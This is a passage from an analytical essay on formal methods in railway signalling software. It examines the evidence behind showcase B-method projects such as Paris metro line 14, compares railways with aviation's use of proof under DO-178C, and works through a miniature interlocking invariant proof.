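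Among types of system, interlockings came first in both the ASTRail questionnaire and the small X2Rail-2 one, but most of the famous deployments are train protection and control systems for metros. I don't think these facts conflict. An interlocking's rules come in tables, and its safety requirements are easy to write in logic, so it suits model checkers and is convenient for university research. But size makes interlockings hard to check. In the late 1990s researchers could check only portions of one, and large stations remained hard for years afterwards. Many people have therefore worked on interlockings, often on a part of one. Developing a whole train protection system with B takes a large team at a supplier, and there are few such teams, but each product can then run on many lines.

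Engineers have also used B for smaller equipment, developing the software for platform screen doors in several installations around the world. These doors must open only when a train's doors line up with them. Supervision and automatic driving also appear in the ASTRail answers, but less prominently.

Adoption looks slow outside the specialist suppliers. In 2020, Rizopoulos and colleagues judged that most organisations developing signalling systems had not yet successfully adopted formal methods, and found very few studies of why. X2Rail-2's respondents mainly blamed the learning curve, but also the methods' reputation for being too hard for ordinary engineers. The ASTRail project spent two years comparing tools and modelling a new kind of train control, but the models were academic exercises and not part of a product. In 2026, Basile and colleagues report that the only effect on how the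 project's industrial partner develops software was a greater awareness of what formal methods can do.

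## Do showcase projects distort the story?

The published case for formal methods in railways rests on a handful of projects, reported mostly by people who built, sold or paid for the software. This distorts the evidence on how well proof works more than the evidence on who uses it. A supplier knows whether it developed a metro's software with the B method, but not how many errors the same engineers would have made without it, because nobody developed the same software both ways.

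### The same few projects

Nearly every overview mentions line 14. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, surveyed industrial use in all sectors and used SACEM, line 14 and the Roissy shuttle as their railway examples. Ferrari and ter Beek start their mapping study with line 14 and Roissy, then add Rio and a check of the European train control standard. Leuschel cites line 14 and Alstom's U400. The 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues runs from SACEM through line 14 and Roissy to the Canarsie line and U400.

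A project described in several papers is still one observation. Woodcock and colleagues took their figures for line 14 and Roissy from a 2007 article by Abrial, the inventor of B. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for wider use of verification, took most of its railway references from an earlier survey by ter Beek and colleagues. Details also change in the retelling. Woodcock and colleagues report that SACEM had 21,000 lines of code, 63% of them safety-critical, which is about 13,000 lines. The developers counted 9,000 critical lines.

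The first-hand reports mostly come from insiders. Bonvoisin, Boulanger and Gallardo all worked on RATP's side. Thierry Lecomte of CLEARSY wrote the 2009 version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, co-wrote a later version, and co-wrote the 2026 history with five others. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) also cites line 14. Both versions of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* make the no-bug claim about line 14 in almost the same words. In CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022), the claim had grown to "bug-free generated software for more than 20 years of operation".

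Insiders may be right, and outsiders can rarely see a supplier's error logs. The insiders also have different interests. CLEARSY sells work that uses B. RATP had paid for the project, so it had a reason to call it a success, but it also had to run trains on the result. Boulanger and Gallardo published the anomalies that RATP's team found. CLEARSY's account of line 14 omits them.

### Which projects get written up

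A team whose formal project failed has little reason to write about it. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 projects, in 48 cases directly from participants, and 92% reported that formal methods had improved quality, while none reported a decline. But the researchers had started from projects they knew had used formal methods, and they call theirs a "highly biased sample".

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 teams try formal methods, and 100 succeed and 100 fail. If 60 of the successful teams and 5 of the others publish a report, then 92% of the reports describe a success, although the true rate is 50%. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real shares, which is the difficulty.)

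The teams that choose formal methods are unusual too. In the same survey, half the projects had staff with considerable experience of the techniques, and only 8% introduced them to a team with no experience. Lecomte (2020), in *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, writes after twenty years in the business that not everyone is able to abstract, refine and prove. Engineers who can do these things may well write better code than average with any method, so some of the success attributed to formal methods may be due to the team.

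One of Woodcock's cases points the other way. The Japanese firm FeliCa Networks put 50 to 60 people, none of whom knew the formal notation VDM++, to work on the software for a payment chip. They found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, and the firm credited VDM++ directly with finding 278 of them. However, the team wrote and tested formal specifications without proving anything, so the case provides little evidence about whether ordinary engineers can manage proof.

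Confidentiality, by contrast, hides ordinary use. Only 18 of Ferrari and ter Beek's 328 papers document the development of a real railway product, and 222 have academic authors only. Of the 79 industrial papers, 61 appeared at conferences, perhaps because journals can require more data than a company is willing to disclose. The number of industrial papers fell after 2015–2016. Ferrari and ter Beek say that some methods may have become routine by then, but that a study of research papers can't settle this. CLEARSY wrote in 2009 that Siemens and Alstom claimed to develop most of their safety-critical software with B. If so, there are many unreported projects besides the famous ones. Companies may also have abandoned attempts without outsiders ever hearing of them.

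The most serious gap is the lack of comparison groups. Ferrari and ter Beek found no controlled experiments among the 328 papers. Most were worked examples or retrospective accounts by people who had taken part. According to the 2026 history, the Siemens team on the Canarsie line concluded that development with B had cost less overall than conventional development. Siemens didn't develop a second Canarsie system conventionally, so the team must have been comparing the cost with an estimate or with other projects.

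Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, describing the European project 4SECURail, named the lack of a clear cost/benefit analysis as an obstacle to adoption. The project later calculated that the benefits of formal methods would be 5.05 times their cost, a figure that *Software is infrastructure* repeats. The ratio depends on assumptions about savings, because nobody measured projects with and without formal methods.

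The lack of controlled trials can't explain why railways went further with formal methods than other industries, because managers elsewhere lacked the same evidence. Something other than a controlled comparison persuaded RATP and Matra.

### How much can "no bug found" prove?

Line 14's long clean record sounds like strong evidence that its software met the highest safety level. The statistics are less impressive.

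Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per operating hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). If λ is high enough to push this probability below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so it is evidence against a rate that high. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record is about 3/T.

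Now take a line on which twenty trains each run 20 hours a day for 25 years. (These are round numbers for illustration and not line 14's actual operating hours.) That gives

T = 20 × 20 × 365 × 25 = 3.65 million hours

and an upper bound of about 8 failures in 10 million hours. The loosest limit for SIL 4 is 1 in 100 million, so the bound is some 80 times too high to demonstrate it. This doesn't mean that the software is 80 times worse than it should be. It could be perfect, but 25 years without a failure can't show that it meets the limit.

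The clean record also does little to distinguish good software from worse software. A system that fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, ten times the rate SIL 4 allows, has a 69% chance of running for 3.65 million hours without such a failure, compared with 96% for a system exactly at the limit. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising on a conventionally developed line too.

Pooling data from many lines would help. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million hours. One such line would need over 2,000 years to accumulate that, but a hundred lines, roughly the number that use Alstom's U400, would need only about 20. The calculation would work only if all the lines ran the same software and somebody noticed and reported every dangerous failure.

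Assuming that failures are random also makes the clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. Software fails when it receives an input it can't handle, and a metro repeats much the same journeys every day, so a million hours of operation may test little more than the first thousand did. The eight-bit braking program, for example, would never fail on a line where trains stay at or below 15 metres per second, but it could fail if the speed limit were raised.

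In one respect, the evidence from line 14 is stronger than the calculation implies. CLEARSY claims that nobody found any *bug*, and harmless bugs are far more common than dangerous failures, so finding none is stronger evidence than seeing no dangerous failures. But a harmless bug is easy to overlook in service. The claim is more convincing for the testing before the line opened, because testers deliberately look for unusual cases.

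### Failures that practitioners admit

CLEARSY has published some of its disappointments, which are more convincing than its successes because publishing them goes against its commercial interest. In one case, it worked with the chip maker STMicroelectronics on a method for getting from a formal specification to a circuit design by proved steps. They applied it to a memory protection unit, the part of a chip that controls access to its memory. According to CLEARSY (2009), an STMicroelectronics engineer compared the result with the same unit designed in the traditional way.

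*Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, in its later version, reports that the proved design used a similar number of gates, had an architecture that was easier to analyse and passed the product tests. Yet the technique "failed to find its audience". Engineers had to describe the system dozens of times at different levels of detail. They also had to keep revising the models until they were stable, which in the worst case took 190 iterations and five major reorganisations. The work tied up CLEARSY's best practitioners. If the paper had reported only the quality of the finished circuit, the project would have looked like a success.

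The second case is Composys, a CLEARSY tool that generated readable documents from formal models. In the 2009 version of the paper, it looks like a success. CLEARSY had used it on platform doors for RATP so that railway experts who couldn't read the models could still check them. CLEARSY stopped maintaining the tool in 2012, and by the later version of the paper it had also given up the approach behind it. The models described complicated systems, such as military vehicles, on a single level because refining them would have taken too much effort. Engineers used them to find ambiguities in documents and did little to prove that the systems behaved correctly. The paper's date matters because companies tend to write about a tool while it is new and seldom report what became of it.

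CLEARSY also describes proved systems that did the wrong thing. One metro autopilot couldn't stop a train at a platform because of an error in its specification. A model of a USB device passed its proofs even though one condition was too strict. When engineers animated the model (ran it step by step on a screen), they saw that it didn't follow the USB protocol.

Signalling suppliers have published much less about their setbacks with formal methods. GEC Alsthom's admission that a team dropped part of a proof to meet its deadlines is a rare example. The lack of reports of abandoned projects probably reflects what suppliers choose to publish, since it would be odd if they had never abandoned one in thirty years.

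### Errors that proof found after testing

The best reply to these objections is that proof exposed dangerous errors on SACEM after testing. Engineers had applied both methods to the same software, so the tests serve as the comparison, and the argument doesn't depend on an absence of faults.

Woodcock and colleagues describe a similar case from the chip industry. In the 1980s the British firm Inmos was developing a floating-point unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic with fractions. It had used a software package for this arithmetic with its earlier processors. When researchers tried to prove that the package followed the international standard, they found errors in rounding and in the calculation of remainders. One of them, Geoff Barrett, later said that only a very small class of test inputs would have revealed the errors.

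Selective publication can make such findings look more common than they are, because proofs that reveal no errors are less interesting to publish, but the reported errors are still real. Anyone can confirm one by running the program on the input that triggers it, which isn't possible with a claim that a system has a clean record.

These cases don't show whether *proof* was necessary. The SACEM team examined the specification afresh, and the same people might have found some of the errors by spending the same time on more tests or careful reading. The cases also don't show how many errors the proofs missed. Inmos's finished unit had two bugs, one from a faulty translation program and the other from a manual change to the translated code. Both got in after the steps the proof covered.

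### What a fair comparison would need

ter Beek and Ferrari (2022), in *Empirical Formal Methods*, set out how researchers could test formal methods properly. An experiment needs a group that uses the method and a control group that does the same task without it. The researchers must decide beforehand what to measure, and stop other differences between the groups from influencing the result. For example, if the same engineers build a program conventionally and then build it again with B, they will already understand the problem the second time.

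For signalling, a trial could give several teams the same written requirements for an onboard speed check and choose at random which teams use B. All teams would get the same budget, including training. Testers who didn't know which versions used B would then run the same tests on every version and count errors by severity. The trial would count errors because dangerous failures in service are too rare, as the calculation above shows. Each group would need several teams so that one brilliant engineer couldn't decide the outcome.

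Such an experiment would be expensive to run with professionals. Students would cost less, but they work on small problems without the deadlines a supplier faces. Ter Beek and Ferrari point out that experiments always trade off control against realism.

Two existing comparisons come fairly close, both from outside railways. In one, Inmos ran a conventional development of its floating-point unit alongside a formal one, and the formal one finished at least three months earlier. Each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. The comparison used a real product, but there was only one team on each side, and the formal team had expert help from Oxford University.

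The other concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that the same automatic test generator found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC, 202 in LLVM and none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The testers did not need the suppliers' error logs. GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers could still run a similar test on interlockings from different suppliers, some proved and some not, using one set of generated traffic scenarios, if the suppliers agreed.

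A trial in signalling would also need a third group that develops software conventionally but spends as much on independent checks as the B teams spend on proof. CLEARSY's 2009 paper reports that RATP ended up with roughly as many people verifying the process and its documents as the supplier had engineers producing software. Line 14 therefore had both proof and exceptionally heavy checking, and its record can't show how much each contributed.

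## Does railway signalling really lead aviation?

Railway signalling leads aviation on some measures but not on others. In the best-known railway projects, engineers prove more of the software's required behaviour than their counterparts in aviation do. Aircraft makers seem to rely more on automatic analysis of finished programs, and their industry has written rules for replacing a test with a proof. Nobody has measured which industry uses formal methods in a larger share of its new systems.

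### What aircraft makers prove

Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178, which grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. They write high-level requirements for the software as a whole and break them down into low-level requirements for individual functions (small named pieces of code). They then write source code, which a compiler translates into the binary code that runs on the aircraft. At each step they check the result against the step before. *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts this checking at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's cockpit software.

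Unit tests, which test each function separately, take a lot of that effort. Airbus has replaced some of them with "unit proof". An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a precondition and a postcondition, as SACEM's engineers did, but does so during the design, before the code exists, so the postcondition can't simply describe a bug already in the code. A tool then tries to prove that the function, written in C, does what the postcondition states. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus did this for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military aircraft. Airbus began with a tool called Caveat on the A380 in 2002, and by 2018 it was moving to Frama-C, a newer set of tools for C programs.

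Airbus also uses Astrée, a static analysis tool that tries to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as the overflow at 256 in the braking program. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues report in *Formal Methods* that Astrée proved this without human help for flight-control software on the A340 and A380.

Other tools analyse the binary code and calculate upper limits on the time and memory it can use. A flight-control program repeats its calculations at short intervals, and each round has to finish before the next is due. The calculated time limit holds for every possible run, including those that were never tested. SACEM's engineers had to rely on simulation to check timing.

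Dassault has experimented with formal verification since 2004 on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to show that a few hundred assumptions in the software hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Most of these assumptions are limits on a number. One Frama-C analysis proved about 85% of the assumptions by tracking the range of values each variable can take, and automatic theorem provers dealt with the rest. The initial set-up takes about a person-month and saves about that much manual work on each later release. Dassault had never tested these assumptions, because its engineers judged such tests costly and inconclusive. The proofs therefore replaced justifications made by hand, rather than tests.

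The C-130J military transport is an early example of formal methods in aviation. Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a language and toolset for proving properties of Ada programs, on the aircraft's control software in 1997. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) reports that BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. Moy manages SPARK at AdaCore, which sells it.

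Avionics companies also make wide use of SCADE and Simulink, neither of which requires proof. The American firm Rockwell Collins went further and translated its engineers' Simulink models into input for a model checker. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes the software that selects what each cockpit display shows, including after a component fails. The engineers wrote 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. One of the software's five components had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, which the model checker could handle because it represents large sets of states together instead of listing them individually.

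Rockwell Collins also took part in a US Air Force trial in which one team used model checking on the flight-control logic of an unmanned aircraft and another team tested the same logic. Model checking found 12 errors and testing found none, although the testers spent almost 50% more time. But the testers didn't run a full test programme, and three of the errors came from requirements that nobody had implemented yet. Lockheed Martin, which had built the software, classified none of the 12 as errors that could affect flight safety.

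### Putting a proof in place of a test

The 1992 version of the standard, DO-178B, treated formal methods as an addition to testing, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative way of complying. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proof to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false. Wiels notes in *Formal Methods in Aerospace* that developers must still test the software on its actual hardware.

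Testers record which parts of a program their tests have run. If no test has run a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong in the program. A proof doesn't run the code, so replacing tests with proofs loses this record. DO-333 makes up for the loss with four other checks.

For example, a function might limit a commanded rudder angle to 25 degrees either way. It must output −25 for any command below −25, 25 for any command above 25, and any other command unchanged.

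1. Developers must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof. If the proof assumes that the command never exceeds 100 degrees, somebody has to show why it can't.
2. The requirements must give an output for every possible input. If "in between" excludes 25 itself, nobody has specified what happens at exactly 25 degrees, and the proof will succeed whatever the function does there.
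3. Data must flow only where the design allows. Suppose the function also overwrites the stored airspeed. The angle is still right in every case, so the proof about the angle succeeds, but another part of the software now works with a wrong airspeed.
4. The program must contain no code that serves no requirement. People have to look for this code by review or some other non-formal analysis, because a practical proof tool would miss some of it.

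These checks can't find every missing requirement. If the rudder limit should shrink as the aircraft speeds up but nobody has written that down, the function can still pass all four checks.

Unit tests run the binary code, but the proof is about the source code, so developers must also show that what they proved still holds after compilation. Airbus analysed the compiler's output, including the effects of compiler settings. Moy describes a different approach for SPARK, in which developers compile the preconditions and postconditions into the program as runtime checks and then run their integration tests. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, one of its checks will very probably fail. The developers then repeat the tests without the checks and compare the outputs, in case the checks themselves changed the program's behaviour.

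This gives good confidence but no proof. CompCert, a compiler proved correct, offers a stronger guarantee, and Airbus was introducing it on operational projects in 2018. On line 14, Matra compared the output of two separate translators from B to Ada, which would miss an error common to both.

In February 2017, five years after DO-333 was adopted, Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it. Some companies may have used it without saying so, and Airbus's first unit proofs predate it. Still, as a seller of proof tools, Moy had good reason to name a project if there was one to name.

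### Which industry has more published projects?

In *Survey on Formal Methods for Railways*, Ferrari and ter Beek call signalling "a fruitful playground for formal methods" and cite a survey by Woodcock and colleagues that identified transport as a primary field of application. Of the 62 projects in that survey, 16 were in transport, 12 in finance, 9 in defence, 7 in telecommunications and 5 in office and administration, according to *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short summary by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues.

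These numbers can't show that railways lead aviation, because the survey doesn't divide transport into trains and planes. The nine defence projects could also include work on military aircraft. Bicarregui and colleagues stress that theirs is not a statistical survey. They also received few reports on model checking, which Rockwell Collins used for its cockpit displays.

Expert opinion is more favourable to railways, though less clearly than one might expect. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. None of the questions compared railways with aviation. One comment grouped "aerospace, railway, nuclear" as "enlightened industries". Fifteen other comments gave examples of systems that people trust even though their designers didn't use formal methods, and airplanes were among the examples.

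The most direct comparison in the survey comes from Abrial, the inventor of B, who called railways "fervent adopters" and wrote that aerospace companies "firmly resist". He said this was because managers don't want to disrupt working methods that took great effort to install. Miller gives a similar account from inside the industry, saying that once a company has trained hundreds of engineers in one set of tools and the authorities have accepted the process, it needs a very compelling reason to change. But Airbus had been replacing tests with proofs for well over a decade, so "firmly resist" is a better description of aviation's attitude to B than of its attitude to formal methods in general.

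In 2024, ter Beek and colleagues listed railways among the well-known success stories of formal methods, and in 2025 ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi called railways by far the richest source of such stories. Two of those three also co-wrote the 2026 history of formal methods in railways, so they know that field especially well. Railways are probably ahead of aviation in published projects, but this is based on specialists' impressions, since nobody seems to have counted projects in both industries the same way.

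### Which uses formal methods in more of its new systems?

The evidence here comes from a few large companies. According to the introduction of the 2018 Airbus paper, the company was deploying its new process, which combines proof, static analysis and testing, on all new avionics software projects. But the results section mentions two medium-sized projects, and the conclusion describes use on all new projects as an intention, so two is the safer figure. Airbus planned to continue with two larger projects, including the flight warning computer for its single-aisle aircraft, and the share of its projects using the process may well have grown since then.

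Brahmi and colleagues also write that completely formal development was still not quite practical for most avionics software. In railway signalling, CLEARSY reported in 2009 that Siemens and Alstom claimed to develop most of their safety-critical software with B. If both statements are accurate, two leading signalling suppliers in 2009 were well ahead of where Airbus was nine years later. However, CLEARSY sells B tools and was reporting the suppliers' claim second-hand. Its statement also doesn't cover smaller suppliers, and Airbus's figures don't cover Boeing, so the question remains open for the two industries as a whole.

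### Which proves more about its software?

Railways lead here, at least in their best projects. Airbus's unit proofs show that each function does what its low-level requirement states, which is much more than showing that the software won't crash. But Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it had to rely on reviews and tests to show that the functions together do what the software is meant to do.

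Suppose a high-level requirement makes the rudder limit shrink as the aircraft speeds up. One function calculates the limit from the airspeed, a second applies it, and a third calls the other two. If the low-level requirement for the third function puts those calls in the wrong order, the software will always apply the limit for the previous airspeed. All three functions can still pass unit proof, because each one meets its own low-level requirement.

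In a B development, the engineers could write the high-level requirement as an invariant of the whole model. The wrong order would then leave a proof obligation that nobody could prove. Line 14's proofs connected a model of the safety-critical software to the code in this way, but they left the same kind of gap one level higher, between the written requirements and the model.

Aircraft makers have also checked broader properties, such as those of the Rockwell Collins displays, but on design models. Wiels reported in 2013 that this kind of model checking had not yet received any certification credit, so developers still had to do the other checks. Proofs about source code and analysis of binaries did receive credit.

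Airbus's choice of tools helps explain the difference. Wiels lists five criteria that the company set for formal methods: soundness, cost savings, the ability to analyse unaltered programs, usability by normal engineers on normal machines, and a fit with the DO-178B process. B does badly on analysing unaltered programs because developers have to produce the program by refinement from the start, whereas Caveat and Astrée can check C code written or generated in the usual way.

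Aviation may lead railways in checking shallower properties, such as memory use, running time and the absence of run-time errors. Airbus has used static analysis for certification credit on many products, to show that memory use and running time stay within limits. In railways, the famous B projects dealt with functional correctness. Static analysis was used to check the Rio de Janeiro metro's train protection software for run-time errors, but there is less published evidence that railways use such tools routinely.

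### Where has proof replaced more testing?

Both industries have dropped tests because of proof. Matra went further than Airbus, and did so before Airbus began on the A380. It did no unit testing on any of line 14's proved software, while Airbus replaced unit tests only for parts of its programs. Under Airbus's newer process, engineers choose between proof and testing for each function, but they still have to test assembly code, which the proof tool can't handle. Brahmi and colleagues expected that proof could cover about 90% of the implementation.

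The two companies also had different reasons for using proof. SACEM's developers turned to it because they doubted that testing could make the software safe. Aviation had less cause for doubt. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Airbus wanted cheaper verification, so it had no reason to prove a function that it could test for less. It aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, and in 2018 its engineers were confident of a 50% cut on their first two projects, though they had no firm measurements.

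## Is the signalling problem unusually easy to specify?

The core of signalling is easier to specify than most safety-critical software, partly because a train can't steer off its track, and partly because engineers divided the railway into simple pieces and kept complicated functions out of the software that safety depends on. But an easy specification can't fully explain why formal methods took hold, because signalling suppliers everywhere deal with much the same trains and points, and most of them probably don't prove their software correct.

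The closed-domain explanation has five premises:

- A railway has few kinds of object. Trains, track sections, points, signals and routes cover most of what an interlocking deals with.
- The track layout is fixed, so engineers know in advance everywhere a train can be.
- Most of the relevant facts are discrete. A section is occupied or free, and a route is locked or unlocked.
- The main hazard fits on one line.
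- Engineers settled the rules for avoiding it long before they had computers.

If all this is true, the specification can be short, complete and unlikely to change, and a proof is feasible and worth paying for.

Basile and colleagues mention two early studies that show how short a requirement can be. In one, two trains running around a circular track with six sections must never be on the same section. In the other, a car and a train must never both be able to cross where a road crosses a railway. A model checker verified both requirements.

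### A miniature interlocking

Suppose that tracks A and B merge at a set of points. Route A leads from the signal on track A over the points, which must be in the left position. Route B leads from the signal on track B over the same points, which must be in the right position. Four Boolean variables, each either true or false, describe the situation:

- `lockA`: the interlocking has reserved route A for a train
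- `lockB`: the interlocking has reserved route B for a train
- `left`: the points are in the left position (if false, they are in the right position)
- `clear`: there is no train on the points

(Real points can also be somewhere in between. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, uses separate variables for left and right, and an axiom that they are never both true.)

The rules are:

```
request A:  IF not lockB and clear
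            THEN lockA := TRUE, left := TRUE
request B:  IF not lockA and clear
            THEN lockB := TRUE, left := FALSE
release A:  lockA := FALSE
release B:  lockB := FALSE

signal A is green when lockA and left and clear
signal B is green when lockB and not left and clear
```

A release happens once the train has passed the points. The invariant is that the two routes are never both locked:

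*not (lockA and lockB)*

The proof takes a few lines. At the start neither route is locked, so the invariant holds. A request for route A can lock it only if `lockB` is false, and it doesn't change `lockB`, so the routes can't both be locked afterwards. The same argument works for route B. A release only unlocks a route, and a train moving onto or off the points changes only `clear`, which isn't in the invariant. Every event therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds in every state the interlocking can reach.

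Now remove `not lockB` from the rule for route A. The proof fails at that rule, and a model checker would produce a counterexample like this one:

| Event | lockA | lockB | left | clear | Green signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | true | none |
| Signaller requests route B | false | true | false | true | B |
| Train passes signal B but hasn't reached the points | false | true | false | true | B |
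| Signaller requests route A | true | true | true | true | A |

In the last row, signal B has gone back to red, but the train has already passed it. The points are moving in front of that train, and another train has a green signal to proceed towards them. A tester could easily miss this fault, because if they request route A while the train from track B is *on* the points, `clear` is false and the faulty interlocking correctly rejects the request.

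Eriksson does the same with a more realistic layout with eight routes. He removes from one signal's logic the check that the track beyond the points is free. The solver then finds a case in which the signal is green while a train stands on that track. Counterexamples from industrial systems typically contain thousands or millions of Boolean variables, and Eriksson's paper is mostly about picking out the few that explain the failure.

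### Why the software suits proof

The proof above treats events one at a time, which is how signalling software works, though it would be a dangerous simplification for many other programs. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* describes a loop in which the interlocking reads its inputs, computes its responses and then sends commands to the equipment. On line 14 this cycle took 360 milliseconds. Nothing interrupts the computation, so no variable changes halfway through it, and each cycle behaves like one operation of a B machine.

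Software is much harder to reason about when it has several threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time). Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* predicts that B will scale to larger programs than anyone has yet tried, but only if those programs don't use threads.

According to the same paper, interlocking needs Booleans, the braking calculation needs integers, and a description of the track needs tables of integers. All of these are convenient for proof. Integer arithmetic is exact as long as the numbers don't overflow, whereas the usual computer arithmetic for fractions rounds its results. The track layout doesn't change while the program is running, so the tables can have a fixed size. This means the program doesn't need to request more memory as it runs, and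 a loop that goes through a table always ends.

Because the software runs on a fixed cycle, the train position it uses can be out of date. At 80 km/h a train travels 8 metres in 360 milliseconds, so the position can be off by that much. Engineers have to allow for such delays in the safety margin.

### From one hazard to 55 rules

The invariant of the miniature interlocking is that routes A and B are never both locked, which does not by itself prevent a collision. Suppose an engineer changes the release rule so that route A unlocks as soon as the train passes signal A. The interlocking can then lock route B while that train is still rolling towards the points. The invariant still holds, so the proof succeeds, but two trains can collide.

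The remedy is another rule, about when a route may unlock, and real interlockings need many such rules. *Industrial-Strength Verification* describes SafeCap, a tool that checks the site-specific programs of British interlockings. Its developers accept that everybody agrees on the basic principles, no collisions and no derailments, but call it "almost hopeless" to verify them in the strictest sense. Drivers can read a signal only from a short distance, trains brake differently, and drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal. SafeCap therefore checks 55 signalling principles that experts derived from the basic ones. One is that no train may be on a set of points when the interlocking commands them to move.

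Some railway operations require an exception to the one-line rule that two trains are never on the same section. The rule would forbid coupling two trains or letting them share a platform. British railways allow both and rely on staff and operating procedures to keep them safe. SafeCap sometimes reports violations that the designers intended, for example so that a train can couple to the front of another.

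The requirements must also cover more than safety, because an interlocking that never locks a route satisfies the safety invariant. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues, 2016) adds the requirement that no train should wait in a station forever.

So the fourth premise is only half true, because a usable specification is longer than the one-line statement of the hazard. The 2009 version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that even a single sentence of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics when engineers formalise it and make its jargon explicit.

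The fifth premise, about settled rules, may matter more. SafeCap's developers don't try to prove that their principles are sufficient to prevent accidents. They rely on expert review, risk assessment and what they count as more than two centuries of operating experience. Railways therefore had a tested list of rules before anyone wanted to prove software against it. An industry without such a list has to write one first, and then find out from its own accidents what is missing. (The British list isn't universal. The principles vary between regions and change over time.)

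The advantage is smaller for newer kinds of train control. Basile and colleagues point out that the European standards are written in natural language, sometimes with diagrams, which leaves room for ambiguities and inconsistencies. Researchers on the 4SECURail project modelled how one radio control centre hands a train over to the next, a task nobody had a century of experience with, and found problems in the standards for it.

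### How much does state explosion matter?

The miniature interlocking has four Boolean variables, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values. Each additional Boolean variable doubles that number. The British interlocking programs that SafeCap checks have 1,500 to 2,500 Boolean variables and 100 to 200 integers. Their developers put the number of potentially reachable states at around 2²⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 600 digits.

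Model checkers can represent many states together, but this does not always help enough. Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of railway interlocking*, report that they had verified a small Belgian station with the model checker NuSMV but failed with larger ones. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes checking 137 properties on an interlocking of realistic size. Its model relied on an assumption that fails at larger stations, where several interlockings communicate with one another.

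Cappart and colleagues turned to statistical model checking, in which a tool runs many simulations and estimates how likely a property is to hold. This works for larger stations, but it doesn't guarantee that the tool has covered every case, and that guarantee was the main reason for using a model checker.

The proof of the miniature interlocking suggests another way out, because it never listed the 16 combinations. It went through the events and showed that each one preserves the invariant. SafeCap works like this. With about 50 invariants and 10,000 possible updates of the state, it has to prove

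50 × 10,000 = 500,000

statements, and this number grows only in proportion to the size of the system. In one project, with 190 routes and 64 sets of points, SafeCap needed less than five minutes on a 16-core computer.

The drawback is false alarms. The prover doesn't establish which states the interlocking can reach, so it may report an event that breaks the invariant only from an unreachable state. For example, suppose two sections of a route both hold a set of points in place. To save processing power, an older interlocking may check only the later section before moving the points. This is safe because the interlocking locks both sections together and always frees the earlier one first. If the prover includes a state where only the earlier section is locked, it will report a danger that can't arise. Someone then has to add an invariant about the order in which sections become free.

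SafeCap's developers report fewer than one such failure per 10,000 provable statements, which would be fewer than 50 in 500,000. Some alarms about impossible situations are also useful warnings, because the situation becomes possible if another engineer later changes the order in which the sections become free.

Limbrée and colleagues split large stations into components and verify them separately. This is possible because most interlocking properties are local, as ter Beek and colleagues explain. Whether it is safe to move a set of points, for example, usually depends only on nearby track. Commercial tools that combine induction with fast solvers have since verified many real interlockings.

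State explosion is therefore a weak objection to the closed-domain explanation. It makes a specification hard to *check*, but a large station's specification is no harder to write than a small station's, because the rules are the same and only the track plan differs. The locality that makes large stations manageable also supports the idea that railways are an unusually convenient domain.

### What stays outside the model

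Braking is a continuous process that depends on speed, slope, weight and the condition of the rails. Engineers rarely prove anything about the physics directly, and instead replace it with a cautious assumption. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Déharbe and colleagues, 2017) does this for Octys, a train control system on several Paris metro lines. Each train has a protection zone, and its own brakes guarantee that it stays inside. The models include the requirement that a train stops before the limit of its authority to move. They don't predict how it accelerates, and assume only that it may do so at any time unless it is braking in an emergency.

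This makes the proof simpler and stronger, since it covers every possible pattern of acceleration. But the guaranteed braking is an assumption that people have to establish with physics and measurements.

Leaving things out also risks omitting something important. Comptier and colleagues imagine a "back-door" function, described in a remote part of the documents, that bypasses the mechanisms they have proved safe. The only remedy they know is to check every section of the source documents against the models.

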